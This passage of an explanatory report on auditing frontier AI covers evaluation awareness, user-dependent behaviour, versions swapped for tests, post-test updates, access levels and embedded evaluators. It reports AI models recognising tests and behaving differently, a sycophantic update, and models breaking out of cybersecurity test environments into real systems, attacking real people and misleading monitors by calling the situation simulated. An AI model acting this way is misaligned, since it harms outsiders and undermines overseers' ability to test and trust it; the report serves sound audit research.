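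Errors in scoring are harder to see, because a faulty scorer's results look like a good one's. Most large tests use a second AI model as the judge. *OpenAgentSafety* compared such a judge with simple rules that check what changed on the computer. The two seldom disagreed, but when they did, the judge had typically passed a run in which the rules detected harm, such as a leaked document. If a judge recognises only half of all failures, the auditor needs twice as many clean tests to support the same claim. False alarms also create work. In 3 million tests, a judge that wrongly flags one output in a thousand leaves people 3,000 cases to check.

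The calculations that follow the scoring can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes five faults that can silently change or reverse an audit's conclusion. In one, a step that should alter the test questions does nothing, so the model appears robust to a change that was never made. In another, the program that should find the answer in the model's reply extracts the wrong text. The study checked five safety benchmarks on two open models against six requirements, and none of the ten benchmark-model combinations met the standard for confirmatory evidence. It recommends that auditors withhold a result until they have validated the scoring and disclosed how they did so.

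The formulas also depend on the system behaving the same way in testing as in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Most tests record only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that auditors can learn more by measuring how likely the model was to fail. A model may refuse two requests, but its chance of answering could be one in a hundred for the first and one in a billion for the second. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the elicitation probability. An auditor can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same request, or calculate it from the model's internal probabilities if the harmful reply is a fixed text.

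The method uses only the highest of these probabilities, because they account for most of the danger. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. It then plots each of the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. The auditor can extend the line to one request in 100,000, for example, to estimate how dangerous the worst request is likely to be in a deployment of 100,000 requests.

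Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. In a smaller, more realistic trial that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed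 more than half the time.

This improves on counting failures because it can warn of a risk before any failure occurs. But the largest deployment in the study was at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model handles billions of requests. The test requests and the deployment requests also came from the same source, and nobody adapted their requests to the model.

Later work found that the forecast can fail even without clever attackers. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a type that reliably breaks the model, a test of a million prompts will probably contain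 none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts does not predict failures on the rare ones. Jones and colleagues had an AI write all the requests for a substance from the same kind of instruction, so their requests were probably more alike than those of real users.

Another approach is to make rare failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then add up the harmful answers, weighting each by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model answers harmfully 40 per cent of the time, and each of those answers is 4,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.4 ÷ 4,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples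 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which an auditor may not get, and it still relies on an AI judge. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

Estimates for still rarer events can mislead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with one to four layers. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero, although the true probability was not zero. An auditor who relied on that estimate would report that the failure cannot happen. The best choice among the remaining methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors assessing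 catastrophic risk may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the straight line would predict their worst failures. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. A model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In one of their experiments, the score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak a password later in the reply. It did not, but they advise checking any model trained this way with measurements not used in training.

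## When the system that was tested differs from the system in use

Test results predict harm only if the system people use behaves like the one the auditor tested. Their behaviour may differ for four common reasons. The model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test or appear to come from a tester. The company may submit a special version for the audit, or change the system afterwards. People may also use the system with tools or safeguards that the test didn't include.

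### Models that recognise the test or the tester

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations and coding sessions, 746 in all. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 on a similar benchmark, and up to 0.95 when the records showed AI agents at work.

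These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, but models also raise the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs that looked for scheming. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Models may recognise tests more often than these rates suggest, because they can do so without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

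A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. Several teams have shown that it can, by altering the internal activity that corresponds to awareness of a test and finding that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Such experiments require access to a model's internals, which Anthropic has for its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses what the company reported about Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of the test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The direction matters because the audit will be too favourable if the model behaves better when it notices a test, and too harsh if it treats a simulation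 as permission to misbehave.

A clean run is not evidence of safety if an agent got stuck before it could do harm, or if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. If such a model recognises 99 per cent of an auditor's 10,000 clean tests, only 100 of them are evidence, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. The unrecognised tests are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because extreme scenarios, which auditors need in order to study catastrophes, are probably the easiest to recognise.

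Models also misclassify real use as testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models labelled the sessions as tests about half the time. A model that behaves well only when it classifies a session as a test would therefore behave well in a good deal of real use, but one that becomes careless in simulations would sometimes be careless with real people.

A model may also adjust its behaviour to who it thinks the user is. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an experiment on this separate ability, which it calls user awareness. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with four groups of 70 user identities: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. They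 put each user's name, email address and occupation where the tool would normally hold such details. For every identity, Claude received the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks, all unrelated to who was asking. It had to state its confidence that it would act on its own choice in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard exam questions, grade an assistant's answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

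The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard question, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest shifts. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought different treatment, and think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of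 training.

They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned who the user was in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so 64 per cent of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3 per cent of the time, although their behaviour still shifted. An auditor could therefore find no sign of recognition in a model's reasoning and wrongly conclude that it had treated her like any other user.

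These shifts probably would not turn a failed audit into a passed one. Most of them concern what a model predicts about itself or how it grades, and the rate of outright refusals hardly changed. In a pilot, tasks with clear-cut answers showed no effect. The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a trusted tester who gets more help with borderline requests would overestimate how much help a stranger gets. But auditors tend to be people whom models treat differently. When the team repeated the experiment on the model GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An auditor can reduce the problem by running the same tests under many identities, including ordinary ones, and reporting how much the results vary.

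Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a related distortion in audits of political bias. These audits usually give models a fixed questionnaire and place them on the political left, but the results partly reflect how a model adapts its answers to the person it assumes is asking.

### Versions prepared for the test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Jetta and a Passat both met it in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University also drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*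 (2014) that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A third diesel car, from BMW, mostly met the limit on the same routes.

Volkswagen recalled the cars in December 2014 to repair them with a software update, but when California's regulator tested them again in 2015, their emissions on the road were still too high. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 American cars contained software that detected the test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The cars ran their emission controls fully only when they detected a test. Volkswagen then disclosed that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

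Regulators had certified these cars for years because everyone knew in advance exactly what the official test would be. The road test worked because it measured emissions where they did harm and lacked the signals the software used to detect a test. It also required only a few cars, since a car that emits fifteen times the limit does so on nearly every trip. A comparable test for an AI model would have to find failures that may occur only once in a million conversations.

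An AI company can send the tester a different model from the one it releases, so it doesn't need software that detects a test. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score, which put Maverick in second place, came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena ranked the released version a few days later, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had called the high-scoring version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena then changed its rules.

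*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors too high on average, because it would be the score most inflated by chance. A company that commissions several safety tests and publishes only the best result gains in the same way.

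A company could submit one version of a model for a safety audit and release another, as happened with the leaderboard. To guard against this, an auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, together with the instructions and filters around it, and compare these with what the company releases. Anyone can check the weights of an openly released model such as Llama in this way. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot see which weights produced an answer.

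### Changes after the test

Even an honest company that tests the same model it deploys may soon change that model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what had gone wrong. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update because the other results were good. Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,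 which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

An outside audit of GPT-4o completed in March 2025 would have described a model that behaved noticeably differently from a later version with the same name. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. A yearly audit, such as Illinois now requires, might have tested one of those versions and missed the rest. Suppose each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that five updates introduce at least one is then 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵), which would more than cancel the reduction in risk that many audits achieve.

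Testing again after every update helps only if the tests are precise enough to detect the change. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic describes how it trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Early training for the first included exercises meant to teach it to stay within appropriate limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure at an impossible task. Training for the second left these out. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the differences Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, which probably made the model more misaligned than later ones.

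### Different tools, safeguards and surroundings

Mythos 5's faults were discovered through cybersecurity tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth. In each test the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the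 time of its July report had not noticed the activity.

The tests differed from ordinary use in several ways that made harm more likely. Anthropic had told the models to attack something, and some worked for more than a day without a person stepping in. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the released products, because the testers wanted to know what the underlying models could do. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Testing without filters is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone removed them. But it removes a layer of protection during the test, which the auditor has to replace with a secure test environment.

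In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment because, it said, the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now sees both biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written.

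Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier safety reports, but its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret, because the exercise was a simulation and the models that said so were right.

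Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents acted against real people during a test. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that the agents would have the tools a real attacker has. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise an auditor could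 explain away almost any alarming result.

Cutting agents off from the internet protects outsiders but makes a test less like the use it is meant to predict. The UK AI Security Institute tightened access and redesigned its evaluations before it resumed its riskiest tests. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These measures allow more realistic tests at a given level of danger, but testers who want to know what a model would do with full access to the outside world still have to grant that access or simulate it convincingly.

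The models a company uses internally may also differ from its public products. Staff may work with a model for weeks before its release, or with one that the company never releases, and that model may have different filters and wider permissions. One of the four models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, which an audit limited to released products would not have covered.

### Keeping a finding up to date

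Auditors cannot test every future version and setting, but they can state which ones their conclusions cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on. A finding might hold for a named version of a model, with a given set of filters, used through a chat website and without internet access. If any of these changed, the finding would lapse automatically. Meta's substitution and OpenAI's update would both have broken such a condition, so readers would have known that the earlier result no longer applied.

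It is hard to decide which changes should void an audit's finding. If every change does, a company that adjusts its system each week will hardly ever have a valid finding. If only major changes do, someone has to judge in advance which are major, and OpenAI misjudged its April update even after testing it. The company also has the most to gain from calling a change minor. An auditor could instead set measurable triggers, such as retraining, a new tool, or a shift beyond a stated margin in results on a fixed set of tests. The last trigger can miss a real deterioration that falls inside the margin, as the two versions of Mythos 5 show.

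Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth periodically, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily, such as the model's responses and settings. This would cost less than repeating the whole audit, but auditors would have to be available at short notice, and a company under pressure to release a model may not want to wait for them.

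Continuous monitoring can catch problems that no test anticipated, but only if the monitor recognises them. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records after the event, would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning can also hide harm, however. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

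Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring about the past only to the extent that Claude can recognise Claude's misbehaviour. Monitoring also comes too late for anyone harmed before it detects a problem, and this delay matters far more for a weapon than for a chatbot that flatters its users.

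The remaining remedy is to look at real use, where a model has no test to recognise. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Auditors cannot have this kind of evidence before a model is released.

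Two specialists disagree about how much auditors should rely on samples of real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior without it detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study of user identities, is not convinced by random samples of real conversations because, he argues, they don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

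Chiodo's proposal handles the recognition problem better than a more realistic test would, because testers would have to make that test more convincing each time models got better at recognizing it. The proposal works well for common harms such as sycophancy, which would show up in a few thousand conversations. But Steinhardt's objection is decisive for rare and catastrophic harms. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably include none of the few in which someone is trying to build a weapon, and by the time one appeared, the harm might already have happened. Auditors still need deliberate attacks and invented scenarios for these harms, even if the model sometimes recognizes them as tests.

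Auditors can combine the two approaches by replaying real conversations. They take a conversation between a person and an older model, remove the model's last reply and have the new model write another. This gives them realistic requests before the new model is released, although privacy law limits which conversations they may read. The replayed conversations can still carry traces of the old model. Even after Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages, the models judging the conversations scored them differently depending on which company's model had taken part in the original. Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. If the new model is an agent, it may take an action that the old one never took, and the auditor must then simulate what happens next because there is no record of it.

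## What auditors can detect at each level of access

An auditor who can only send a model questions cannot tell which weights produced the answers, or use the methods that estimate rare failures by altering a model's internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies what a company can let an auditor see.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box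 access gives the auditor information about the system, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three types. An auditor can have a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on, or read every document about a model without being able to query it.

### Black-box access

Auditors who query a model can prove that it has a flaw by finding one working attack, but they cannot show that a flaw is absent, even if a long series of tests finds nothing. They also try only the inputs they think relevant. Casper and colleagues point out that this misses failures that typical test sets don't bring out, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

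A black-box auditor also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. If a system refuses 10,000 harmful requests, the refusals may all come from a filter, and the model itself may help anyone who gets past the filter. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's inputs and outputs without consent.

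Companies risk little by letting auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, which may be why they prefer this kind of access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

For some claims, more queries may not help. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective. If so, the audit's miss rate for that flaw is 100 per cent, and a pass does not change the probability that the model has it. They accept behavioural tests as evidence about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but not as evidence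 that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

Passing an audit provides no evidence that a model lacks a hidden objective if the model can hide it perfectly, but the models tested so far do not hide perfectly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took severely harmful actions in an exercise built to study such behaviour. If 20 per cent of models have a hidden objective and an audit exposes it in a third of those models, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 20 to 14 per cent. This evidence is weak, and it will get weaker if models become better at recognising tests and behave differently when they do.

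Seth and Sankarapu also claim that governments now demand proof of such properties. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. For each, they compared the access its accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the access outside evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap, and they found one in all seven of their main cases. California's SB 53 received the worst of their three ratings.

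These ratings depend on how Seth and Sankarapu interpret what a law assumes. SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require anyone to prove that a model lacks hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a company may satisfy a statute through documents and its own attestations, so the law often doesn't make the demand in their title. Their finding that outsiders could not check the underlying safety claims is better supported.

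### White-box access

An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, because gradients show which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. She can also alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They also argue that a system that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has only withstood queries, because the attacker had more options.

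Later results support them on detection. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They also cite a study of models that reason at length before answering, in which the models' internal intention to refuse a request dropped sharply just before the final output. Nobody could have seen this drop from the output alone.

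A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Researchers also have to train a probe on examples of deception, so it may miss kinds they have not thought to stage.

The most direct test of access is for one group to train an objective into a model and for other teams to try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise blind. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal computations, did materially better than the team without access to the data. This fits Casper and colleagues' view that queries are not enough. But the teams differed in both tools and data, so the exercise does not show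 which kind of access made the difference. Only one team lacked the data, so its result could also reflect its skill. A cleaner experiment would give many similar teams the weights, the training data, both or neither.

White-box access would therefore narrow the gap Seth and Sankarapu describe without closing it, as they concede. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron can represent several unrelated things. One popular method for untangling them, the sparse autoencoder, has done worse than linear probes in several practical tests, and worse than random baselines in one study. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which evaluators who already test models before release would also use three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching, in which a researcher copies activity from one run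 of the model into another to see what it causes. They also want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence. That limit would be useful even if the pilot failed, because it would stop a company from citing good test scores as proof that its model has no hidden objective.

The auditee's main risk is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the filters that surround the released product. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

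Researchers also disagree about who should have this access. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes in fields such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box evaluations, because the information is sensitive and errors could do serious harm. Private auditors could handle black-box tests, governance and security. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The comparison describes how regimes divide the work, but not which division works best. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, since most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. The UK government has managed to hire such experts for its AI Security Institute, but the institute tests models only when companies agree. A public auditor would therefore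 need a legal right of access as well as expertise.

### Outside-the-box access

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can misjudge a company even when her findings are correct, because some flaws lie outside what she examined. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model is not. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous in combination. A company may protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. The auditor can find such problems only if she knows what systems exist and how they connect.

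An auditor also needs to see earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Records of a release decision can also reveal ignored warnings, such as the expert testers' doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

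Training records may also be the best evidence about hidden objectives. An auditor who finds that training rewarded deception has found a cause, even if the finished model conceals its objectives well. Seth and Sankarapu's scale obscures the value of these records by ranking all access in a single order, with outside-the-box access below grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues, however, list evaluations of data and methods as impossible with white-box access alone. An auditor with full access to the weights and no access to the training data would score near the top of the scale but could not check what the company had trained the model to do.

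Documents are limited evidence because the company writes them and usually chooses which ones to hand over. They may also describe a procedure that staff don't follow. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because "they can't get anything done". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team should match the development team role for role, since it cannot audit a role it doesn't understand.

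Chiodo is right about governance. A completed release checklist does not show whether the person who filled it in felt free to say no, so an auditor has to ask. Staff can also point her to the few documents that matter. But the objection goes too far for records that software can search. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident by searching a large archive of transcripts, and an outside auditor with the same archive could have found it without interviewing anyone. Employees may also be mistaken or loyal to the company, so an auditor needs documents to check what they tell her.

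This is often the most sensitive access for the auditee to grant. Training methods and data are much of what distinguishes one developer from another, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas between them. The records can also contain users' personal data.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds access and time, so the auditor has to take less on trust.

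| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a claim it supports | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–$600,000 |
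| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving her | The company's capability tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and all relevant staff; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
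| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams; continuous | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Audits at the first two levels can reveal mistakes and sloppiness, but are less likely to expose fraud. An AAL-2 audit can catch a company that publishes only its favourable test results, but it cannot rule out a secret training run, because the auditor looks only at samples. Even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy someone who believed that the company would exploit any chance to deceive.

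Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, because both depend on tools and institutions that were not ready. An auditor must account for how the company uses its computing power to rule out hidden training runs, and they call this accounting technically challenging. Secure environments that protect both the model and the auditor's tests had worked only on small systems outside production. AAL-3 also requires a body that inspects the auditors, and payment from someone other than the auditee. AAL-4 adds physical tests of hardware and probably needs government involvement. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

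### What companies have granted so far

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed practice as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and a few had early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen models' written reasoning or internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited. Evaluators mostly tested models once and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes didn't name them. Casper and colleagues had found much the same in January 2024, when the known outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access and a little documentation.

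Auditors gained wider access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already announced a similar plan, under which METR now works inside Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with quite different tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

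*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims the team will test. One is that training did not reward subversion, which Apollo can check against training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The others are that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

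METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

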